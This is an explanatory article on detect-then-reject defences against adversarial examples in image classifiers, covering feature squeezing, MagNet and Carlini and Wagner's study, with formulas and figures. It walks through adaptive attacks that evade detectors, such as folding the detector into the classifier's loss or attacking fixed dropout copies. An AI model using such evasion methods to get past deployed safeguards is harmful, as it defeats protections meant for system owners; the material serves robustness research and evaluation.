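# Detectors that reject adversarial examples: feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC and DLA, and how they fare against adaptive attacks

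## How a detector is added to a classifier, and how it is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong but a person would not. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks that classify images, though malware and spam filters have the same weakness. One family of defences, called detect-then-reject, adds a detector that tests inputs for tampering. When the detector flags an input, the system withholds the classifier's answer.

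Feature squeezing, MagNet, NIC and Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA) are the best-known detectors of this kind. Each caught most of the adversarial examples in its designers' tests. The dispute since then has mostly been about adaptive attacks, a harder test in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to fool the classifier and the detector together.

### Small changes, and two ways to measure them

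The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that an image classifier, GoogLeNet, labelled correctly, and added faint noise computed from the network itself. The noise shifted the pixel values by only 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and to a person the result looks like the same photograph. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. The simplest defence, refusing to answer whenever the classifier is unsure, therefore fails, because it would have accepted the altered image and might well have rejected the original.

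How much an adversarial example differs from the original picture depends on how the difference is measured. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between two pictures is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number, however many others have changed. For example, a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Shifting every one of them by 8/255, about 3% of the full range, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing only one number, from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 1 on both measures, which makes it a much larger change than the first by L-infinity but a smaller one by L2.

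*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) concedes that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. Researchers use these distances anyway because they make it possible to test whether a defence holds against every change up to a stated perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). Real attackers need not keep to a budget, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence which fails under these artificial limits will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too, and that seems right.

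Three collections of images turn up in nearly every experiment:

- MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.
- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes, 32 by 32 pixels each.
- ImageNet has much larger photographs, in 1,000 classes.

### How attackers make adversarial examples

The basic attacks all use gradients. Anyone who has a network's parameters can compute, for each number in the picture, whether raising or lowering it slightly would increase the network's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. An attacker keeps the network fixed and uses these gradients to change the picture so that the loss rises, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the network so that the loss falls.

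The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its true label, θ the network's parameters and J the loss. The method changes every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. It works because many small changes add up. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. The method was designed to be fast and to demonstrate this linear effect. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it alone to test a defence, since many defences stop it almost perfectly but stop few other attacks.

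Projected gradient descent repeats the step many times. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied, the attacker starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step of size α along the sign of the gradient, and pulls the picture back inside the budget if the step has carried it out. Then the attacker does it again:

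xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)))

where Π stands for the pulling back. The worry with any such search is that it gets stuck somewhere mediocre. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from classifiers standing on their own, though. A detector gives the attacker a second quantity to control, and the search may then go less smoothly.

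The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and pushing the loss up, it looks for the smallest change that yields a particular wrong label t. (An attack with a chosen label is targeted; one that accepts any wrong label is untargeted.) In its L2 form the attacker solves

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance. In the second, Z stands for the logits, the classifier's raw scores for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The difference inside ℓ is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit, so it becomes negative once the target leads. The setting κ (kappa) controls how large a lead to aim for. At zero, any lead is enough. A higher κ produces examples that the network misclassifies with more confidence and that more often fool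 other networks, but it requires a larger change to the input.

The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never flips, and if it is too large, the picture changes more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run a binary search for the smallest c that works. When comparing versions of the attack, they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 gradient steps each.

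The attack depends on using logits rather than probabilities. Near the original picture, the target class's probability barely responds to changes, but near the boundary between classes it responds sharply, so no single value of c suits the whole path. An attacker who adds a detector's score to the objective faces the same problem. A badly scaled score can make the attack fail, which can make a weak detector look strong.

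### The option to refuse

An ordinary classifier has to return one of its labels. Give a digit classifier a picture with no digit in it and it will output a digit all the same. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, treat this lack of an exit as one of the reasons adversarial examples succeed. They define a defence as a function with one extra output, "reject", alongside the usual classes. The path of an input through such a system is short:

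input → classifier's label and detector's score → compare score with threshold → label or refusal

The detector computes a single score for each input. It may use the image itself, the activations (the numbers that units inside the network output for that input) or the classifier's final probabilities. If a high score indicates tampering, the system rejects every input whose score reaches a threshold and returns the classifier's label for the rest.

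The threshold can be set using only clean data. Meng and Chen choose it on clean validation images so that the share wrongly rejected stays below a limit that suits the application. The practice has changed little since. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trains a second network, the verifier, and scores each input as one minus the probability the verifier gives to the classifier's chosen label. For each predicted class, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of clean inputs' scores. About one clean input in twenty should therefore exceed the threshold, and 5.55% of the CIFAR-10 test images did. The 95th percentile is an adjustable choice, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs.

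Researchers had spent several years trying to make networks label adversarial examples correctly, with little success, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes the turn to detection as a response to that difficulty. Detection also looks easier, because a detector only has to notice that an image has been tampered with, not recover its correct label. Meng and Chen had a geometric reason to expect detection to work as well. If natural images occupy a thin surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible images, adversarial examples probably lie off it, and a detector that measures distance from the surface doesn't need to know how the attacker works.

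A detector is one more function that an attacker can probe and optimise against. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors in 2017. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are equivalent, up to computing time and a factor of two in the allowed perturbation size.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a description of the attacker. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study distinguishes three attackers, who all have access to the classifier but differ in what they know about the detector. The terminology is confusing because "black-box" is used for two of them.

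| Attacker | Knowledge of the detector | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Unaware that it exists | "Blackbox" in Meng and Chen |
| Limited-knowledge | Knows its design and how the defender trained it, but not its trained parameters | Grey-box; "black-box" in Carlini and Wagner |
| Perfect-knowledge | Knows everything, parameters included | White-box |

Meng and Chen report results against "blackbox" attacks, in which the attacker knows all of the classifier's parameters but does not account for MagNet. Elsewhere in the field, "black-box" usually describes an attacker who does not have the classifier and can at most send it queries. Meng and Chen's attacker is very weak against the defence, despite being strong against the classifier.

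A perfect-knowledge attacker adds a term for the detector to the objective and runs the search as before. A limited-knowledge attacker has no detector to compute gradients from, so they train a copy in the same way on similar data, attack the copy, and rely on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. Carlini and Wagner point out that this experiment is only worth running when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded, because otherwise the answer is already clear.

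Security engineers mostly follow Kerckhoffs' principle, that a system should stay safe even when the attacker knows how it works and lacks only a small secret such as a key. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle strictly to adversarial examples, calling a defense's success against a zero-knowledge attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". They add that Carlini and Wagner now regret not saying so in their 2017 study and discourage citing it to justify testing against such an attacker.

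Meng and Chen think it is nearly impossible to defend against a white-box attacker, so they propose defending against a grey-box attacker instead, with a random choice among many detectors serving as the secret key. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. One can reasonably doubt that a collection of neural networks meets these conditions.

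### Scoring a detector

Detectors are scored mainly by two rates. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly rejects. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, so either rate is nearly useless without the other. For example, a detector that rejects every input has a perfect detection rate but also rejects every clean input.

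Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms. Carlini and Wagner (2017) note that a detector with 60% accuracy might be very useful or entirely useless. On a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, a detector reaches 60% if it catches a fifth of the attacks with no false alarms, or if it catches every attack but rejects four in five clean inputs. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

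That curve, the ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies across its full range. The area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. *RAID* (2020), which proposes its own detector, interprets the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

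A deployed detector uses one threshold, but the AUC averages over many, including ones that would be unacceptable in practice, so it can be a poor guide to how the detector performs in use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier had an AUC of 64.5%, above the 50% expected by chance, against a Carlini-Wagner-style L2 attack on CIFAR-10 that took the verifier into account. At a false positive rate of 5%, however, it caught only 2.7% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% that rejecting inputs at random at the same rate would catch on average.

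A likely explanation is that an adaptive attacker only needs to bring an input's score below the threshold. Scores just below the threshold are still higher than those of most clean inputs, which raises the AUC. The choice of distance also matters. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the verifier on L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, which on a CIFAR-10 image can never exceed an L2 distance of 1.74, but the L2 attack had a budget of 3. Against projected gradient descent within the L-infinity budget, the verifier caught 38.8% at the same false positive rate.

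The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of rejected inputs that are adversarial, and recall, which is the same as the detection rate. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 depends on how common attacks are, because precision does, and attacks tend to be very common in test sets. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, sets its threshold for a 2% false positive rate and computes F1 on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it doesn't predict the F1 score an operator would see in practice.

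Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. Out of 10,000 inputs, it will reject about 500 clean ones and catch 0.95 attacks on average, or about 526 false alarms for each attack caught. The detector's F1 score is 0.95 on a balanced test set but about 0.004 on this traffic. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% without reducing the detection rate would still leave about 105 false alarms per attack caught. Reaching one false alarm per attack caught would require a false positive rate of about 0.01%.

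Whether 500 is too many depends on how much harm a refusal does. Carlini and colleagues observe that any loss of performance on clean inputs may be unacceptable where attacks are rare and a successful one does little harm. False positives are also a concern for language models. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety rules, at a false positive rate of 5% and at a stricter 1%, because false alarms use up analysts' time.

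All of these measures score the detector separately from the classifier. The system's owner cares whether the two together ever release a wrong answer, and Tramèr defines a measure of this called robust accuracy with detection. It is the share of inputs for which the system labels the clean version correctly and, for every change within the budget ε, either labels the altered version correctly or rejects it. Rejecting a clean input counts as a failure, so a system that rejects everything scores zero.

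Few papers report this number, but Tramèr shows how to bound it from the ones they do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error on clean inputs)

A detector with a 5% false positive rate that misses 5% of attacks, attached to a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time, should score at least 85%. The true figure may be higher, because an input can count towards two of these rates and so be subtracted twice. An AUC alone gives no useful bound, because it determines neither the false positive rate nor the share of attacks missed. The formula also assumes that the measured share of attacks missed is accurate. The definition covers every change within the budget, but an experiment tests only the changes its attacks find. If those attacks were weak or ignored the detector, the 85% is only a guess for stronger attacks or ones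 designed to evade it.

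## The first ten detectors and the study that broke them

Between August 2016 and April 2017, seven papers proposed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples or reducing their effect. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten in their 2017 study. Most of the designers had tested their methods against early attacks such as the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which alters only a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner used their own L2 attack and always targeted a chosen wrong label. They reimplemented the seven methods that had no public code.

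Their attack has no perturbation budget, so it nearly always succeeds eventually, and its success rate alone means little. A more useful measure is how much further an attacker has to move an image to get past the defence as well as the classifier. Without a defence, the average L2 distance was 2.05 on MNIST and about 0.2 on CIFAR-10.

### What each method measures

Three of the methods train a neural network on both clean and adversarial images. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrained the classifier itself with one extra output class for adversarial examples. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to label each image clean or adversarial. The detector in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues,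 2017) is also a separate network, but its input is the activations of the classifier's inner layers rather than the image.

Another three use principal component analysis (PCA), which expresses an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called components, and ranks the components by how much the training images vary along each. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, flag an image when its weights on the lowest-ranked components are unusually spread out. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, train the classifier on only the top few components, so that an attacker gains nothing by changing the rest. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, apply PCA to the outputs of the classifier's convolutional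 layers, which slide small filters across the image. A chain of simple linear classifiers, one for each layer, then uses the results to label the image as normal or adversarial.

Two methods use other statistical tests. Grosse and colleagues' other proposal tests whether a batch of images comes from the same distribution as a batch known to be clean. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) reject an image if its activations lie too far from those of training images with the same label.

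The last two detectors disturb the computation. Feinman and colleagues run the classifier many times while switching off random units, a technique called dropout, and reject images whose answers vary too much. Li and Li blur the image before classifying it, replacing each pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 square around it. The blur and Bhagoji and colleagues' method never reject an image, so they are detectors only in a loose sense.

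### Attacking the classifier and the detector as one network

The methods that train on adversarial examples did very well on MNIST against an attacker unaware of the detector. When Carlini and Wagner trained them on examples from their own attack, Grosse and colleagues' extra class caught 98.5% of new ones and Gong and colleagues' network caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, a 70% detection rate came with a 40% false positive rate, which is too high to be practical. Gong and colleagues had reported over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but against fast gradient attacks. In their own tests, a detector trained on changes of 0.03 per pixel caught 99.97% of attacks of that size but only 0.3% of attacks of size 0.01.

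Because the detector is part of the classifier, an attacker who knows about the extra class can run the ordinary attack on the retrained network and pick any target except that class. This attack succeeded every time, and the average distance on MNIST rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%.

Gong and colleagues' detector is a separate network, so the attacker has to satisfy two networks at once. The designers had tried a "second-round" attack, in which they took images that already fooled the classifier and perturbed them again using the detector's gradients. The detector still caught all of them. Carlini and Wagner instead merged the two networks into a single function, G. Write Z for the classifier's logits over its n ordinary classes, and D for the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Then

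G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for an extra "adversarial" class

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 10. If D is 0.5, the extra class scores 15, which is higher than 10, so G labels the image adversarial. If D is −0.5, the extra class scores only 5, so G returns the classifier's label. (This requires the highest logit to be positive. If it is negative, the order reverses.) So if G gives an image an ordinary label, the classifier gives it the same label and the detector accepts it.

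The attacker can now treat G as an ordinary classifier and substitute it for Z in the Carlini-Wagner loss. The attack succeeds when the target class t scores higher than every other label, including the extra class. Once t leads among the ordinary classes but the detector still flags the image, the difference inside the loss reduces to D(x′) · Z(x′)ₜ, and the search can lower the detector's logit. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, at an average distance of 2.31, which is 13% more than the distance needed without the detector. On CIFAR-10 the increase was under 5%.

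G uses logits, which keeps it close to linear, so one value of c can work throughout the search. Carlini and Wagner used logits in their basic attack for the same reason. Adding the detector's probability of "adversarial" to the loss instead would cause a scaling problem. A probability computed from a logit by the usual sigmoid function has a slope of 0.25 where the logit is 0, but only about 0.00005 where the logit is 10. A value of c large enough to shift an image that the detector flags confidently would be thousands of times too large near the threshold, and a value that suits the threshold would be too small to move the image from its starting point. The search would then find few evasive images, and the evaluator would wrongly report that the detector is robust. DLA's designers later reused the logit-based attack on their own detector.

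Metzen and colleagues had tested their own detector more thoroughly than most. They built an attack that combines the classifier's gradient with the detector's at every step. At some weightings of the two, it pushed the detector's accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier got fewer than 30% of images right. They then trained a detector against this attack, and its accuracy stayed above 70%.

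Carlini and Wagner had trouble training a detector of this design. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, their best version caught 99% of fast gradient and JSMA examples but only 81% of examples from their own attack, with a 28% false positive rate. When they attacked it through G, the average distance on CIFAR-10 rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. They report no test of the hardened version, so their study neither confirms nor refutes its 70% accuracy, which would be too low for most uses even if correct.

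Keeping the detector's parameters secret didn't help much either. For the extra-class method, Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, trained one protected model on each half, and attacked one model using only the other. The attack transferred 98% of the time at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 98% at 5.1 for unprotected models.

### Principal components and the blank border of MNIST

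Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that their detector reached an AUC of 100% on MNIST against both attacks they tested. They also tried an adaptive attack that searched for adversarial images whose spread on the low-ranked components stayed within one standard deviation of the clean average. The search found none on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

The explanation was a quirk of the dataset. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the pixels around the border are almost always zero. The last 74 of the 784 principal components consist almost entirely of those border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training set. Typical attacks brighten the border slightly, and even a tiny change is enormous compared with the normal variation in these components. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed their MNIST score from the 700th component onwards, so it mostly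 measured whether the border pixels had changed.

An attacker can leave the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner restricted their attack to the top components, and the detector missed the resulting images. On CIFAR-10, which has no blank border, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images in the first place. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failed search was therefore weak evidence of robustness. Their search enforced the limit with a logarithmic penalty that grows without bound near the edge of the permitted range. This probably made the search very hard on MNIST, where the slightest change at the border would cross that edge.

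Bhagoji and colleagues did test against an attacker who knew about their defence, and reported that it doubled the resources such an attacker needs. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of the defence, keeping between 9 and 784 components. The best kept 25, and fooling it took nearly three times the distortion needed for the version that kept all 784. But this was a weak baseline, because the networks were fully connected, meaning every unit takes in the whole input, and an undefended convolutional network was both more accurate and harder to fool. Adding the PCA step to a convolutional network brought no benefit.

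Li and Li hoped that their detector would resist gradient attacks because the statistics it uses have no usable gradient. Carlini and Wagner never needed one. Against an unaware attacker, the first classifier in the chain caught 62% of attacks on MNIST at a 37% false positive rate, and 56% at 40% on CIFAR-10. (Li and Li had worked with ImageNet, which Carlini and Wagner did not test, arguing that ImageNet classifiers are easier still to attack.)

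Carlini and Wagner also report a false positive rate for the whole chain of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. These figures deserve some caution because they describe the chain as rejecting an image if any stage flags it, whereas Li and Li describe a chain that clears an image as soon as one stage judges it normal and rejects only what every stage flags. The method looks poor under either rule, since in Li and Li's version each added stage reduces detections as well as false positives, and attacks that the first stage clears never reach the later ones.

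### Density and batch tests

Feinman and colleagues' density score for an image x is

K(x) = Σₛ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

where s runs over the training images with the label that the classifier gave x, φ stands for the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the logits, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. A low score means that x lies far from the typical members of its supposed class. Feinman and colleagues combined this score with the dropout measure and reported an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner tested the two separately.

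On CIFAR-10, density failed to detect adversarial images even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the original, so it looked more typical of its new class than the original did of its own. Feinman and colleagues had found that density fell for about 92% of CIFAR-10 images, but they used a different version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, one that limits the number of changed pixels. Its changes had an average L2 size of 2.70, more than ten times what the L2 attack needs. These larger changes may explain the low density they measured.

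Density did work on MNIST, so the attacker had to take it into account. Carlini and Wagner added a second penalty to the loss:

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m , 0 )

Here m is the median of −log K over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered image scores at least as high as half of them. The logarithm keeps this term on a manageable scale, much as logits do in G. The attack first fooled the classifier in the ordinary way, then started from that result and lowered the combined loss until the detector also accepted the image. The average distance rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for a person to begin noticing that something is wrong with the digit. An attacker with only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used, did equally well.

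The batch test uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between a function's average on one set of images and its average on another. A large value suggests that the sets come from different distributions. In most of Grosse and colleagues' experiments, 50 adversarial examples were enough to detect an attack. The test failed to detect Carlini and Wagner's examples in batches of 100 on MNIST and even in a batch of 10,000 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded that statistical tests would not work without significant modification.

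Gao, Liu and colleagues later made such modifications in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020), where they blamed the failure on how earlier work had applied the test. They replaced the test's standard measure of similarity between images with one based on a deep network, tuned the test for sensitivity, and allowed for adversarial images that are not independent of each other. With these changes, the test distinguished adversarial data from clean data. Work on batch tests continues in *USAD* (2026). Even a very good batch test has limited use as a filter, because it can show that a batch contains adversarial images but not which images to reject.

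### Randomness held up best

The dropout detector measures disagreement between repeated runs of the classifier:

U(x) = average of ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖average of Fᵣ(x)‖²

Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from one run with random units switched off, and U is the total variance of those probabilities across runs. U is zero if every run gives the same probabilities. The detector caught 75% of attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it. Detectors rarely do better on CIFAR-10, which is the harder dataset.

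Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a version of G that used U minus the rejection threshold in place of D. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images, so an evaluator who stopped there would have called it fairly robust. But the scaling problem had weakened the attack again, because U is computed from probabilities rather than logits.

So they left U out of the loss. They made several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, and minimised the sum of their ordinary losses. An image that every copy assigns to the target class will probably get the same label in new random runs, which keeps U low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The average distance rose to 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose to 1.1, about five times the undefended figure but still invisible.

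Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten methods they had not completely broken. An image that fools many random copies of a network is about as hard to make as one that fools a network the attacker has never seen, so the randomness removes much of the advantage of knowing the parameters. They called randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

The blur does the same thing every time, so it doesn't pose this obstacle. When attackers didn't know about it, it corrected 80% of the adversarial examples that had only just crossed into the wrong class. But averaging each 3-by-3 square is the same operation as a convolutional layer with fixed weights, so an attacker who knows about the blur can treat it as the network's first layer and attack the longer network as usual. Against this attack, the blur didn't increase the average distance between the original images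 and their adversarial examples.

### The tally and the advice

Six of the ten methods did much worse than their designers had reported against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. Against attackers who did know, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two made a substantial difference, but only on MNIST. Those two are evidently density and dropout, judging by how much attackers had to change the images. On CIFAR-10, none of the ten forced an attacker to make visible changes.

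Carlini and Wagner concluded from this that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from natural images. Ten failures can't prove that no such property exists, but they show how easily researchers can mistake the traces of one attack for a property of all attacks. The first lesson in Carlini and Wagner's conference talk was to distinguish the two, with the MNIST border as the example.

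They were also blunt about MNIST. Methods that their designers had tested only there tended to fall apart on CIFAR-10, where some could not produce an accurate classifier and others missed even the fast gradient sign method. The study therefore asks designers to use more than one dataset. It also asks them to do the following, and notes that most of the seven papers had done none of it:

- Test with a strong iterative attack, and treat the fast gradient sign method and JSMA as first checks at most.
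- Show that an attacker who knows the defence fails, by building a differentiable function that is lowest when an image fools both the classifier and the detector, and then minimising it with such an attack.
- Report the detection rate together with the false positive rate.
- Release the code.

The second item is the hardest to satisfy, because an attack may fail only because the evaluator chose a bad loss function, as happened in the first attempt on dropout. Many designers went on to run their own adaptive attacks, but a later survey still broke thirteen defences.

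## Feature squeezing: comparing predictions before and after simplifying the image

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified version. Simplification should hardly change the output for an ordinary image, but it often changes the output a lot for an adversarial one, because the attack depends on fine detail that simplification removes. Li and Li's blur, one of the ten methods that Carlini and Wagner defeated, also simplified each image but used only the classifier's output on the smoothed version.

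Xu and colleagues call each simplification a squeezer because it turns many slightly different images into the same one, which leaves an attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. The method does not change the classifier.

### Three ways to simplify an image

The first squeezer reduces the number of colours. To store a pixel value v between 0 and 1 in i bits, it computes

v′ = round(v · (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1)

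With one bit per pixel, every value below 0.5 becomes 0 and every value above it becomes 1. This suits MNIST, where most pixels are already nearly black or white. A change of 0.3 disappears if the pixel started below 0.2 or above 0.8. The classifier's accuracy on clean digits falls only from 99.43% to 99.33%. Colour photographs tolerate less reduction, and people can see the damage below four bits per colour channel.

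The second squeezer is a median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of a small window, usually 2 by 2. It removes isolated specks and keeps edges fairly sharp, so it works well against attacks that change a few pixels drastically. Rounding the colours can't undo those changes. On CIFAR-10, the filter lowers the classifier's accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%, which is too large a drop for a defender who wants to use the filtered image alone.

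The third, non-local means, replaces each patch with a weighted average of similar patches from a larger area of the picture. This tends to cancel out random noise but preserves edges.

Xu and colleagues advise against relying on a squeezer without comparing predictions. If a defender classifies only the one-bit version of each image, an attacker can submit a picture that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.49 or 0.51, and the filter will turn it into whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose. Comparing predictions should catch this trick, because the classifier's output on the grey original will differ from its output on the squeezed version.

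### From predictions to a verdict

The detector runs the classifier on the original image and on each squeezed version. Its score is the largest disagreement it finds:

score(x) = max over squeezers s of ‖g(x) − g(s(x))‖₁

Here g(x) is the list of class probabilities, and the L1 distance ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists. It ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when each prediction assigns probability 1 to a different class.

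The example below uses a classifier with three classes (cat, dog and ship) and two pictures of a cat, one of them adversarial. The probabilities are invented.

| Version of the image | Clean: cat, dog, ship | Distance from original | Adversarial: cat, dog, ship | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | – | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | – |
| Fewer colours | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10, 0.87, 0.03 | 0.16 |
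| Median filter | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.70 |

The clean picture scores 0.20 and the adversarial one 1.70. At a threshold of 1.1402, which Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the detector accepts the first and rejects the second. Averaging the two distances would give the adversarial picture 0.93 and let it through. Because the detector takes the maximum, one effective squeezer is enough to catch an adversarial image, but the most destructive squeezer also sets the score of a clean image.

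Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of a set of clean images exceed it. The threshold ranges from 0.0029 on MNIST to 1.2128 on ImageNet. Since probabilities add up to 1, a single class's probability can change by at most half the score. Squeezing can therefore shift it by no more than about 0.0015 on MNIST before the detector rejects the image. On CIFAR-10, the probability of the top class can drop from 0.99 to 0.42 without a rejection.

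### Results against attackers unaware of the detector

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues ran up to eleven attacks on 100 images that the classifier got right. They used half of the adversarial examples to set up the detector and half to test it. The basic iterative method in the table is projected gradient descent without the random start. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as flat and steps towards the nearest one. The Carlini-Wagner attack has three versions, and the L0 version limits the number of changed pixels. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for attacks aimed at the next class in the list, and the second is for attacks aimed at the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability.

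| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | – |
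| Overall detection rate | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

The MNIST detector combines one-bit colour with a 2-by-2 median filter. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors combine five-bit colour, the same median filter and non-local means. The median filter accounts for most of the detection on colour images, catching 83.6% on CIFAR-10 and 81.6% on ImageNet when used alone. The threshold depends only on clean images, but Xu and colleagues chose the squeezers by trying several combinations and keeping the one that did best across these attacks. Each figure for a single attack is based on only a few dozen images.

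Oddly, the detector does worst against the two simplest attacks. Xu and colleagues suspect that these make larger changes than the squeezers can remove. That may be true of the fast gradient sign method, but on CIFAR-10 the basic iterative method made smaller changes than the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack by both L2 and L-infinity distance. The three attacks with the lowest detection rates on colour images also accept any wrong label, while all the others aim for a chosen one. An attack that accepts any wrong label can push a cat towards a similar class such as "dog", and the resulting image may survive squeezing better than one pushed towards "ship".

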